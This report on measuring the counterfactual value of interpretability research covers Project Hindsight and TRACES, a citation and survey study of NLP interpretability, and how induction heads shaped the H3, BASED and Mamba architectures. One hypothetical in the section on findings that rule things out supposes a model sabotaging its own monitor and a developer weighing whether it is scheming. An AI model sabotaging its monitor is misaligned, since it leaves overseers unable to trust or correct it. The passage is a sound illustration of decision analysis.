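The formula overstates the value of a discovery that people ignore at first, as biologists did with Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. Other scientists took more than thirty years to rediscover the laws, so *T* was long, but biologists recognised the importance of Mendel's paper only at about the time of the rediscovery. Commenters concluded that Mendel was far ahead of everyone and made little difference. An assessor should therefore start counting when people begin to use a finding. If the invented explanation of cheating took two years to reach anyone who could act on it, and behavioural researchers would have found it in three, it would be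 worth 10 units instead of 30.

The chance of rediscovery can also rise over time. Edward Lorenz noticed deterministic chaos in 1961 while running computer simulations. A commenter argued that far more people were running such simulations in each following decade, so someone would soon have seen the same thing. The same argument can be made about interpretability findings that depend on a new tool. Once many groups can train sparse autoencoders, the first group to notice a feature may be only slightly ahead of the others.

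Another commenter thought that even a small lead could be worth a lot. Suppose the world makes one important discovery a year, each depends on the one before, and each is worth $1 billion a year. Making the next discovery a year early brings every later one forward by a year too, so the world stays one discovery ahead and gains $1 billion every year instead of just once. In the example with *v* = 10 and *H* = 5, a one-year lead would be worth 50 units instead of 10. This applies only if the discoveries must come in strict sequence and nothing else delays the next one. If interpretability researchers have to wait for a new model to continue, finishing the previous step early gains them little.

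People can also disagree about whether a discovery was new. Someone in the thread nominated singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that its supporters apply to neural networks. Another participant asked whether it was just another way of describing the breadth of optima, meaning how much a network's weights can change before its performance suffers. If so, the delay for that part of the theory was zero, because people already had the idea. An assessor has to decide exactly what the finding is before estimating how long others would have taken to reach it.

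### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense tried to measure what research adds by working backwards from useful technology, in a study called Project Hindsight. Teams of specialists examined twenty weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for technology that earlier systems with the same purpose had not used, and traced it to the people and ideas behind it. They identified 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, *Project Hindsight*, 1969).

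Of the 710 events, about 91% were technology and 9% were science. Undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3%, or about two events.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned a response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, traced the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemistry technique. About 70% of the events it identified were "non-mission" research, done without regard to any application.

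The two studies covered very different periods. Hindsight considered only work done after 1945, a window of about twenty years, so it was bound to miss much of the undirected research. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, and the non-mission research it found was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation. Its history of magnetic ferrites, materials used in early computer memories, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s, so a twenty-year window would have left out the first decades. In Hindsight's own data, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took twenty or more.

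The figures in TRACES give a rough estimate of the window's effect. Of every 100 events, about 70 were non-mission research, and about 70% of those happened more than twenty years before the innovation. A twenty-year window would keep the other 21, along with about 62% of the mission-oriented events and presumably at least as large a share of the development work. Non-mission research would then make up between 41% and 53% of the remaining events, instead of 70%.

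That is a large fall, but the figure is still far above 0.3%. Each study's result suited its sponsor, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in what the studies counted. Hindsight left out all the science that a new weapon shared with its predecessor. It also studied improvements to established kinds of equipment, while TRACES studied new civilian products. TRACES also had a separate team classify the events for each innovation, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's.

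Neither study estimated *T*. Hindsight came closest when it examined whether the military could have relied on research that others paid for. It found that 95% of the useful knowledge came from work that the Department of Defense had supported directly or indirectly. The department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology in the period, and industry and other federal agencies about $6 billion, so one might have expected around 40% to come from outside. The final report gives this finding as a reason for the department to keep funding its own research. But the figure shows only who paid for the knowledge, and another sponsor might have paid for some of it if the department had not.

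Hindsight also tried and failed to calculate the return on research spending. Over 80% of the events had been used in more than one weapon system, so it was unclear how to divide their cost among the systems. A better weapon also usually depended on many advances at once. In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson called the improvement largely synergistic and reported that only 10% of the innovations behind it existed when engineers designed the earlier system.

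An audit of interpretability faces the same choice of window. Much of mechanistic interpretability is less than ten years old, so a study that traced today's safety practices back three years would mostly find engineering and would miss any basic finding that takes twenty years to become useful. But if alignment researchers need answers within five years, *H* is five, and a benefit that arrives in year twenty doesn't count, however large it is. Defenders of basic interpretability who appeal to the history of science therefore also need to argue that the field has decades to work with, or that its findings become useful much faster than those in TRACES.

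### Average and marginal value

The average value of interpretability research is its total value divided by the number of people or dollars involved. The marginal value is what the next person or dollar would add. Suppose ten teams together produce work worth 100, and an eleventh would raise the total to 103. The average is 10 per team, and the marginal value is 3. If the eleventh team would add 5 by doing other safety work, a funder should hire it for that instead, even if the average in that field is only 6. But the same numbers would be a bad reason to close the ten existing teams, since that would lose work worth 100.

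*T* also depends on how much research the assessor assumes is removed. Suppose two interpretability teams are about to make the same discovery three months apart, and behavioural researchers would need three years. If *v* is 10 units a year, removing the faster team delays the discovery by three months and loses 2.5 units. Removing only the slower team loses nothing, but removing both loses 30 units. An assessor who valued each project separately and added the results would underestimate the field's contribution, at 2.5 units instead of 30.

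Adding up counterfactual values instead overstates the total when findings are useful only in combination, as they often were in the weapons Hindsight studied. If a training fix worth 10 needs both a probe from one team and a dataset from another, removing either one loses the whole 10, so their counterfactual values add up to 20. A funder should therefore estimate the effect of whatever it is deciding whether to fund, either a single grant or the whole field.

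### Rare successes

A few discoveries usually account for most of the value, which makes the average hard to estimate from a sample. Imagine 100 projects, of which 99 are worth 1 and one is worth 400. The true average is about 5. An auditor who examines ten of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the big success and reporting an average of 1. An auditor who looks only at famous results will overestimate the average.

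Counting events doesn't solve the problem, because it gives every event the same weight. One of the few events that Hindsight traced to basic science was the transistor, which transformed the electronics in later weapons but counted no more than a minor improvement to a torpedo. Hindsight's own final report describes it as doubtful that people who wanted a smaller amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids.

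Large successes do not always have large counterfactual value, because problems that look important attract competitors. The best opportunities may be ideas that other experts undervalue. Hindsight found such a pattern in a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the recognised experts. The researcher's peers knew about the work but disagreed with the approach, and the researcher left the group and found money elsewhere. If the peers did not intend to try the idea, *T* was probably long. However, the sample contains only people who turned out to be right, so it cannot be used to estimate how often researchers who break with their peers succeed.

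### Findings that rule things out

Hindsight and TRACES both started from technologies that worked, so their method was poorly suited to crediting research that showed an approach would fail. Such research can be valuable if it saves people time. Suppose twenty researchers plan to spend a year on a method that a published result shows to be useless. Without the paper, they would have discovered the problem themselves after six months. Each could do other work worth 1 unit a year, so the paper saves 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 units. Google DeepMind's report that SAE-based classifiers mostly failed to generalize better may have saved time in this way. If a negative result is wrong, however, it causes a loss, because people abandon a method that would have worked.

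Ruling out an explanation is valuable when it changes what someone does. Suppose a developer catches a model sabotaging its monitor and puts the chance of scheming at 20%. A full investigation would certainly catch a scheming model but means a loss of 30 units, while ignoring a scheming model means a loss of 200. The expected loss from ignoring the incident is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the developer should investigate. If evidence from the model's internals lowers the chance to 5%, the expected loss from ignoring it falls to 10, so the developer can skip the investigation and is 20 units better off on average. If the evidence lowers the chance only to 16%, the expected loss is still 32, and the developer investigates anyway. In that case the developer knows more but makes the same decision, though the evidence could help with a later one.

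## Citation and survey evidence

Citations are the easiest form of uptake to count because they leave a public record. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt so far to count them for interpretability. It tests the complaint that interpretability rarely yields insights people can act on, and so has little effect on how anyone builds language models. It also draws on a survey of 138 people and a reading of the titles and abstracts of several hundred papers. The evidence all concerns natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, between 2018 and 2024, so it bears on alignment only indirectly.

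### How the study worked

The researchers started with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. Since 2020 both have had a track for "interpretability and analysis" (IA), which supplied 477 of the papers. It grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that ran throughout those years. The researchers then added every paper that these conference papers cited or that cited them, producing a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, labels the purpose of each citation (background, use of a method or comparison of results) and marks some citations as "highly influential".

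Most papers in the graph came from outside the two conferences and had no track, so the researchers trained a classifier to guess the track from the title and abstract. It chose correctly among twelve categories about 61% of the time. The researchers also checked it against 556 papers that two of them had read. Every paper it labelled as IA was IA, but it found only 42% of the IA papers. Its 68 errors on this sample must therefore all have been IA papers that it placed in other categories.

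Missing so many IA papers can inflate at least one result, although Mosbach and colleagues argue that it makes their positive results conservative. If the classifier misses an IA paper that cites another IA paper, the citation counts as coming from outside the field, which makes IA look more widely used than it is. The researchers therefore repeated this part of the analysis using only conference papers with known tracks. Those papers contained 2,283 citations to IA work, 846 (37%) of which came from other IA papers. Most of the citations came from outside IA, but that share was about average among the tracks.

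### Citation counts and position in the network

Average citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers raise them. The study instead used the Citation Success Index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. Suppose three papers from one track have 3, 5 and 100 citations, and three from another have 4 each. The averages are 36 and 4, but the first track's paper has more citations in six of the nine possible pairings, so the first track's score is 67%, and it would be the same if the most cited paper had 1,000 citations.

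A randomly chosen interpretability and analysis (IA) paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine translation paper from the same year, where 50% would mean that neither group had an advantage. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than IA that year.

The study also measured betweenness centrality, which is how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. The median IA paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the median paper on large language models (1.95 × 10⁻⁷). The scores are tiny because the graph contains so many pairs of papers, and only the ranking matters. Centrality correlated fairly weakly with citation counts (0.33), so it measured more than popularity.

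Mosbach and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a paper is important to the field. But an IA paper that analyses translation models with a method from linguistics could also score highly because it has links to both areas, even if nobody in either area changes how they work. The links were also uneven across tracks. IA work made up 11.2% of the large language model track's references to papers from the two conferences, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis.

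### What the citing papers did

Researchers cited the most influential IA papers mainly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. They cited the leading papers from other tracks mostly for methods, as expected, since many of those papers had introduced a popular model or dataset. Orgad and colleagues cite the study as showing that most citations to interpretability papers do not credit a change to training, architecture or evaluation. The labels do not establish this, because a background citation may acknowledge the idea that started a project, and a method citation may refer to routine use of a dataset.

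The researchers found 456 papers outside IA with a "highly influential" citation to at least one of the ten most-cited IA papers. Over 33% of the 456 proposed new methods. For example, several new techniques for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, drew on an analysis of what makes such examples work. Several methods for reducing bias drew on datasets that test models for stereotypes.

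These cases show that IA sometimes influences how people build models. The percentage is harder to interpret because many NLP papers propose methods anyway. Among the 50 most-cited papers outside IA, 32% proposed a new method and 34% a new model, so a third may be close to the ordinary rate. The classifier's mistakes add uncertainty because some of the 456 papers may have been IA. If all 68 misplaced papers were among them, the correct share could be from about 21% to 39%, depending on how many of the 68 proposed methods.

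The 50 most-cited papers outside IA provide a more demanding test. Most of them cited some IA work, but 28 had no "highly influential" citation to any of it. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges IA findings but is probably not driven by them. The other 22 papers did have such a citation, which is a respectable number for a small part of NLP. The test also puts IA at a disadvantage because one of the 50, the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, dates from 2018, two years before either conference had an IA track. Even so, this is the study's best evidence against a large payoff, because a field that drove progress in NLP should have had a clearer influence on the most-cited papers.

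### Progress without interpretability

A citation is evidence that someone used a finding, but it doesn't show whether they could have made progress without it. The survey addressed this more directly by asking respondents to rate from 1 to 5 their agreement that the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been slower without IA findings, and that it would have been impossible. Most agreed that progress would have been slower, but not that it would have been impossible.

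This is the only part of the study that asks people to imagine the field without the research. Respondents thought the delay *T* was longer than zero but not infinite. They were not asked how long it was, so someone who thought IA had saved NLP a month could agree, and so could someone who thought it had saved five years. The survey also did not define "progress" or ask what IA researchers would have achieved on other work. One respondent complained that the questions were absolute rather than relative, since research can be useful without being the best use of limited time and money.

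People closer to the field rated its effect on progress lower. This was true of those who worked on IA, those who read more of it than of other topics, and those who often used its concepts. They were not indifferent to it in their own work, as the answers about its influence show:

| Influence on the respondent's own work | Respondents who work on IA | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
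| Changes their view of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Mosbach and colleagues suggest that people inside the field may know it better and judge it more accurately, but they also note that insiders read many average papers while outsiders mostly see the standouts. If a few papers provide most of the value, insiders may be right about the typical paper while outsiders judge the field's total value more accurately. The pattern is at least hard to explain as researchers promoting their own field.

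Respondents also thought IA mattered more for some kinds of work than others. Some 72% called it very important for work on bias, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning, but 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models. The five areas did not include alignment, and the nearest option combined bias, misuse and other effects on society.

When asked what IA research lacked, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified picture of how models work. The next most common complaints were that the research was not useful in practice, did not improve models and was not actionable. Some respondents objected to judging IA by its impact on NLP. One wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science", which is close to Bau's defence of curiosity.

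### Who and what the study missed

The survey respondents were self-selected. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who find interpretability irrelevant had little reason to spend twelve minutes on a questionnaire about its impact. Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered the field important. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, which included only five full professors and one industry practitioner who did not do research. The 61% who did not work on IA were probably still friendlier to it than most outsiders.

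A question at a 2025 workshop supports this suspicion. *Is Interpretability for Control or for Science*, an attendee's account, reports that someone asked a panel how to interest other fields, given that researchers outside interpretability often consider it "not that useful". That was only one person's impression of outside opinion, but the question would be surprising if 96% of researchers in neighbouring fields thought the work was important.

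The study's definition of IA is a bigger problem for measuring the payoff of interpretability. It covers any paper that aims to deepen understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, including studies that only test a model's limitations from outside. The datasets for detecting stereotypes are an example, since researchers can use them without looking at a model's activations. Evaluation was a main contribution of 32% of the 50 most-cited IA papers, and probing was a theme in only 16%. The 29 papers that more than one respondent named as an influence focused more on model internals. About a third of them analysed a model's representations, and five dealt with mechanistic interpretability.

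This also weakens the question about slower progress. Respondents had to imagine NLP without IA, which meant also imagining it without much of the black-box analysis that might have replaced white-box work. A respondent who valued only the black-box studies could still agree that progress would have been slower. To estimate the counterfactual value of interpretability, the survey would have had to ask about NLP without the white-box research but with the rest in place.

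The study's starting set is too narrow because it leaves out the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and posts by laboratories such as Anthropic. Much of mechanistic interpretability first appeared in these places. Some survey respondents named such work, which partly fills the gap, but citation counts that start from ACL and EMNLP will tend to understate its influence.

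Relations between the NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities make citation counts harder to trust. *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts how NLP researchers complained that the newer mechanistic community was reinventing their tools and ignoring about five years of earlier work. If people reuse an idea without citing it, its originators get no credit in a citation graph. If they rediscover it, later citations may go to whichever version became famous, even if it wasn't the first. Many NLP researchers later began calling their own work "mechanistic" to show that they were part of the new conversation, so sorting papers by that word would not separate the communities.

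### Reviewers at a workshop on actionability

Mosbach and his co-author Mor Geva organised a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML in 2025 with Hadas Orgad and four others. In the ICML programme, they wrote that interpretability insights had "rarely influenced real-world AI development". That seems much more negative than the 2024 study's conclusion that interpretability and analysis research had a great impact on NLP. Both could be true if researchers often take up ideas from interpretability but developers seldom do.

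Orgad and colleagues report that reviewers for the Actionable Interpretability workshop flagged 21.8% of submissions as insufficiently actionable. The workshop's call for papers asked for practical applications and for comparisons with techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning, so most people who submitted presumably believed their work was actionable. The rate among all interpretability papers could well be higher.

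On the other hand, a single reviewer was enough to flag a paper. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would have needed to flag only about 8% of papers to produce the same total. The 78.2% of papers that no reviewer flagged did not necessarily succeed. Reviewers can judge whether a paper could help someone make a decision, but they read it too early to know whether it will.

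### Studies of AI safety papers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how interpretability papers affected other AI safety work, though several have mapped the safety literature for other purposes. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and counted work on interpreting highly capable systems as safety research. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. These percentages measure how much safety research was published, not how other researchers used it.

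*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts citations to compare the safety and reliability research of companies and universities, but citation totals don't measure what the cited work changed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzes connections in a set of 6,442 papers and finds that safety and ethics researchers mostly stay within their own field, with a small number of authors and papers linking the two. A similar analysis could test whether interpretability is isolated within AI safety, though this one was not designed to.

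*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a preregistered plan to examine alignment researchers' practices in at least 30 papers, including a group on mechanistic interpretability. In a pilot, none of the papers had independent verification. If that holds in the full sample, citations will be an even poorer guide to payoff, because researchers may be building on results that nobody else has checked.

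### What a better study would need

A study of uptake in AI safety would first have to find the relevant papers. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, an earlier brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, located interpretability research by looking for groups of papers linked by citations. This approach is useful because it doesn't rely entirely on what researchers call their work. A new study would also need to include forum posts and laboratory reports, and to separate white-box from black-box research before counting anything.

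A citation study would have to establish what each citation was for. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025) offers a way to do this at scale. It labels 4,000 passages containing citations by whether they reveal any impact on the citing work. A related tool, Impactrace, applies this distinction to whole careers and institutions, but covers only papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. Someone would have to extend the method to safety papers and check the labels by hand. Coders could then record whether the citing authors had only mentioned a finding, used a method or changed a decision.

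The results would need a comparison group, or they would be as hard to interpret as the 33% in the NLP study. Suppose 12% of citations to interpretability papers reveal a change in the citing work. That would be impressive if the figure for black-box safety papers of similar age and prominence were 4%, but disappointing if it were 20%.

Even a good comparison would not show what would have happened without the research. Economists often estimate this by comparing a group affected by an event with an unaffected group, assuming that the two would otherwise have followed parallel trends. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) tried this method to measure the effect of deep learning on other areas of computer science. Most areas failed its test for parallel trends from 2002 to 2011, before the event it studied.

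Interpretability would probably be a harder case because it grew alongside the work it might have influenced. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that publications on mechanistic interpretability and related methods rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 by 2025, while safety's share of conference papers also rose quickly. Interpretability and the rest of safety research both attracted new people and money, so they would have grown together even if interpretability had contributed nothing to the other work.

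Interviewing the citing authors may work better. For each important citation, an interviewer could ask what they would have done without the interpretability paper, and how many months they would have needed to reach the same point. The answers would be guesses, and people may be generous to work they chose to cite. But each answer would come from someone who had used the particular finding, and would include an estimate of the delay, which the NLP survey did not provide.

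## Induction heads and their influence on model architecture

Another way to study uptake is to follow one finding through the papers that used it. Induction heads are a good case because supporters of interpretability credit them with improving the design of several language models, but the papers that introduced those models support a weaker claim. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, a family of faster alternatives to the transformer, and names H3 and BASED. Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, another state space model.

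### How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If B followed A before, then when A appears again the head makes the model more likely to predict B:

A B … A → B

Suppose a story about an invented character contains the words "Ilda Marsh waved because Ilda", and each word is one token. A language model cannot have learned in training that "Marsh" follows "Ilda", so it has to use the earlier text to predict "Marsh" as the next word. This takes two attention heads in successive layers.

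The head in the earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copies each token's identity into the next position. The induction head, in the later layer, then compares the current token with these copies.

| Position | Token | Previous token, copied in by the earlier head | Does the copy match the current token, "Ilda"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ilda | none | no |
| 2 | Marsh | Ilda | yes |
| 3 | waved | Marsh | no |
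| 4 | because | waved | no |
| 5 (current) | Ilda | because | no |

The match is at position 2, so the induction head copies that position's own token, "Marsh", to the output.

In mathematical terms, a head computes a query *q* for the current position *i*, and a key *k* and a value *v* for every position *j* up to and including it. Its output is an average of the values, in which each position's weight grows with the match between query and key:

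output at *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced H3, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) sketch how two heads can use this rule. In the previous-token head, the query at position *i* encodes the position *i* − 1 and each key encodes its own position, so nearly all the weight goes to the previous token. In the induction head, the query encodes the current token and the key at each position *j* encodes the token before it, so the weight goes to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. One ordinary attention layer cannot do this alone, because the vector for "Marsh" doesn't yet contain anything about "Ilda" when the layer runs.

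### The evidence and its revision

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021, after analysing the weights of very small transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. The heads appeared in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The heads continued repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models could not have memorised.

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, and measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, the improvement came earlier,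 and even one-layer models showed it.

For small models without MLPs, the evidence was causal, since removing the induction heads damaged in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was correlational, so something else that develops at the same point in training could explain the improvement. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for the general claim preliminary and indirect.

Later work found that another kind of attention head matters more in large models. The answer to the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" is "small", which appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier tokens cannot supply it. Other researchers had found heads whose outputs encode the task itself, in this case giving the opposite of a word, and called this encoding a function vector. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve language models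 by ablating each kind and testing how well the models still learned tasks from examples. Performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had started as induction heads and changed during training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Their result concerns accuracy on tasks with examples, so it does not rule out that induction heads matter a great deal for better prediction late in a text. But it makes induction heads a poor general explanation of how large models learn from a prompt. Designers of new architectures were attracted by the claim that induction heads are important, which has held up less well than the account of how they work.

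### H3

Attention is expensive because it compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and a model that is writing text has to keep a record of every token so far. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, *x*, and updates it with each new input *u* to produce an output *y*:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

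*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

State space models did well on audio and other signals but worse than transformers on language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two artificial tasks, chosen because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, the model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In associative recall, it sees several pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and must give the number paired with one of the letters. Two-layer attention models scored 100% on both tasks. S4D, an existing state space model, scored 36% on the induction-head task and 86% on associative recall, while another, Gated State Spaces, scored 7% and 78%.

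Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing models lacked two abilities, remembering a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. In simplified form, where ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item, the layer computes:

**Q** ⊙ SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

**Q**, **K** and **V** are three transformed copies of the input. The shift component delays its input by one step, so each token is paired with the one before it. Multiplying by **V** can then pass "Marsh" on only if "Ilda" came just before it. The diagonal component stores "Marsh", and multiplying by **Q** retrieves it when "Ilda" appears again.

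This closely resembles what the two attention heads do, and H3 is the most likely of the three designs to have drawn on the mechanism. But Fu and colleagues describe the layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an approximation of ordinary attention that needs less computation, and present the tasks as their motivation.

Fu and colleagues then trained models on ordinary text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Lower is better. H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer. This large improvement mostly disappeared once they put two ordinary attention layers back into the models. H3 then scored 19.6, and Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction-head task, scored 19.8. They built their largest models in this hybrid form, where the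 H3 layer made much less difference.

### Recall in real text

A year later, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with H3 and similar designs and found a perplexity gap of up to 2.1 points. To find its source, the researchers separated tokens that a model could predict by recall from the rest. For example, if a text has already mentioned Tim Rice, a model can predict "Rice" after the next "Tim" by recalling the earlier mention. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair that had already appeared in the text but was uncommon in the training data. These tokens were only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the gap on average.

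The calculation uses the models' average loss, the logarithm of perplexity:

share of the gap = (extra loss on recall tokens × 0.064) ÷ extra loss on all tokens

An H3 model with 357 million parameters had a loss of 1.57 on recall tokens, compared with 0.69 for a transformer of similar size. Over all tokens, the losses were 2.34 and 2.25. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens, so they account for (0.88 × 0.064) ÷ 0.09, or about 63%, of the overall gap. The reported share, calculated from unrounded figures, is 66%. The calculation uses only the probabilities the model gives to each next token and a count of word pairs in the training data, so it doesn't require examining the model's internals.

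The result surprised Arora and colleagues because H3 and related models had solved the artificial recall tasks almost perfectly. Those tasks required one recall per sequence, always at the same place, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable places and has a much larger vocabulary. Designers had adopted the artificial tasks because of induction heads, but an analysis of outputs showed that success on them no longer indicated good recall in real text. The researchers replaced them with a harder task, multi-query associative recall.

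They also tested whether recall caused the gap. They added attention to three layers of an efficient attention-free model, but only for tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.0 to 9.5, close to the transformer's 9.4. Adding attention for randomly chosen tokens instead gave a perplexity of 12.9.

### BASED and Mamba

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) built on that study in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, which presents BASED. They used the harder task to show that recall depends on how much a model can store. They also proved that any model with a running summary needs storage that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text to solve the task exactly. BASED combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a short window, such as the last 64 tokens. The researchers suspect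 that the window handles the precise local shifts that recall requires. A previous-token head does this in a transformer. However, they cite *Zoology* and H3 for the need for such shifts. They cite Olsson and colleagues, together with *Zoology*, for attention's strength at recall.

Gu and Dao (2023) give induction heads a more prominent role in *Mamba*, which they say builds on "intuition" from artificial tasks, including induction heads and selective copying. In selective copying, a model must remember some tokens and ignore others scattered among them. Earlier state space models apply the same rule to every token, so they cannot filter by content. Mamba computes the parameters **B** and **C** and a step size from the current token. This change raised accuracy on selective copying from 18% to 97% in an otherwise unchanged model. On the induction-head task, Mamba was trained on sequences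 of 256 tokens and remained perfectly accurate at about a million, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length.

But selection was not a new idea. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case their rule reduces to a gate, a device long used in recurrent neural networks:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *h* is the model's memory and *x* is the current input. The model computes the gate *g*, which lies between 0 and 1, from the input. It ignores the token when *g* is near 0 and replaces its memory with the token when *g* is near 1. Gu and Dao say that this connection determined how they set the step size. They also point out that the step size already varied over time in a 2020 paper they wrote with others, before anyone had described induction heads. The obstacle to selection had been speed, because selection rules out the shortcut that made state space models fast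 to train. Much of Mamba's contribution is an algorithm that removes this obstacle.

Mamba's perfect score on the induction-head task was also a poor guide to its recall in practice. Arora and colleagues tested models with about 1.3 billion parameters on a benchmark of extracting information from documents. A transformer scored 73%, BASED 24%, and Mamba 13%.

| Design | Link to induction heads in the designers' own account | Other sources they name |
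|---|---|---|
| H3 | Two test tasks, which suggested two missing abilities | Linear attention, earlier state space models |
| BASED | A citation for attention's strength at recall, and a test task that *Zoology* had revised | Linear attention, sliding-window attention, hardware limits |
| Mamba | One of two tasks that supplied the "intuition", also used as a test | Selective copying, gates in recurrent networks, H3 |

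Orgad and colleagues are therefore right that induction heads influenced Mamba, but its designers mainly took a task from that research. Potts's claim is fair for H3 but overstated for BASED. The three cases are also not independent, because one well-connected group of researchers took an interest in the finding and kept using it. Tri Dao was a lead author of both H3 and Mamba, and Christopher Ré and Atri Rudra co-wrote H3, *Zoology* and BASED.

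### What the discovery added

The counterfactual value depends on how long these designers would have needed to identify recall as the problem without induction heads. Earlier work on recall suggests they would not have needed very long. Arora and colleagues recount that researchers have built networks for associative recall since at least 1969, drawing on psychological theories of memory. Others used artificial recall tasks to test new kinds of recurrent network in 2014 and 2016, and Fu and colleagues cite the 2016 work as the source of their own recall task. A designer in 2022 who wanted to know why state space models were bad at language could have found such a task in the older literature.

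Other groups were also trying to make state space models respond to content. Hasani and colleagues published one such design, Liquid S4, in 2022. It performed badly in *Zoology*, over four perplexity points behind attention, so the general idea alone was not enough to match attention.

Induction heads gave designers a reason to focus on recall among a language model's many possible weaknesses. Recall tasks already existed, but so did many others, and Olsson and colleagues had connected recall to in-context learning, a widely valued ability. The mechanism also divided recall into two steps, a shift by one token and a comparison, which is more useful to someone designing a layer than knowing that a model scores badly.

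The output analysis in *Zoology* came out in December 2023, a year after the H3 paper. Without the internal finding, designers might have first learned of the problem from this analysis, which suggests that the finding gave them a lead of very roughly a year. The lead could have been longer, because Arora and colleagues say they built on mechanistic interpretability, and without it they might not have thought to sort tokens by recall. It could also have been shorter, because the success of H3 and similar models on the easy tasks made the problem look solved and may have delayed a closer look at real text. Mamba probably gained less than a year from induction heads, since its designers already had gates, selective copying and their own earlier work.

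### Capability and alignment

However much induction-head research contributed to these architectures, the benefit went mostly to capability. Fu and colleagues report that their hybrid H3 models generate text up to 2.4 times as fast as transformers, and Gu and Dao report a fivefold gain for Mamba. Orgad and colleagues list the induction-head case under the development of future models, separately from their examples of safety work. They also note that some researchers consider better performance a dual-use problem. On that view, helping to build faster models could even harm safety. New architectures may also hinder interpretability, because many of its methods were developed on transformers. Barez and colleagues list transfer to other architectures among the field's open problems.

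Potts is confident about the architectural benefits but much less confident about the safety benefits. He hopes interpretability will help with safety in the long run, though he writes that he still has no success story to point to.

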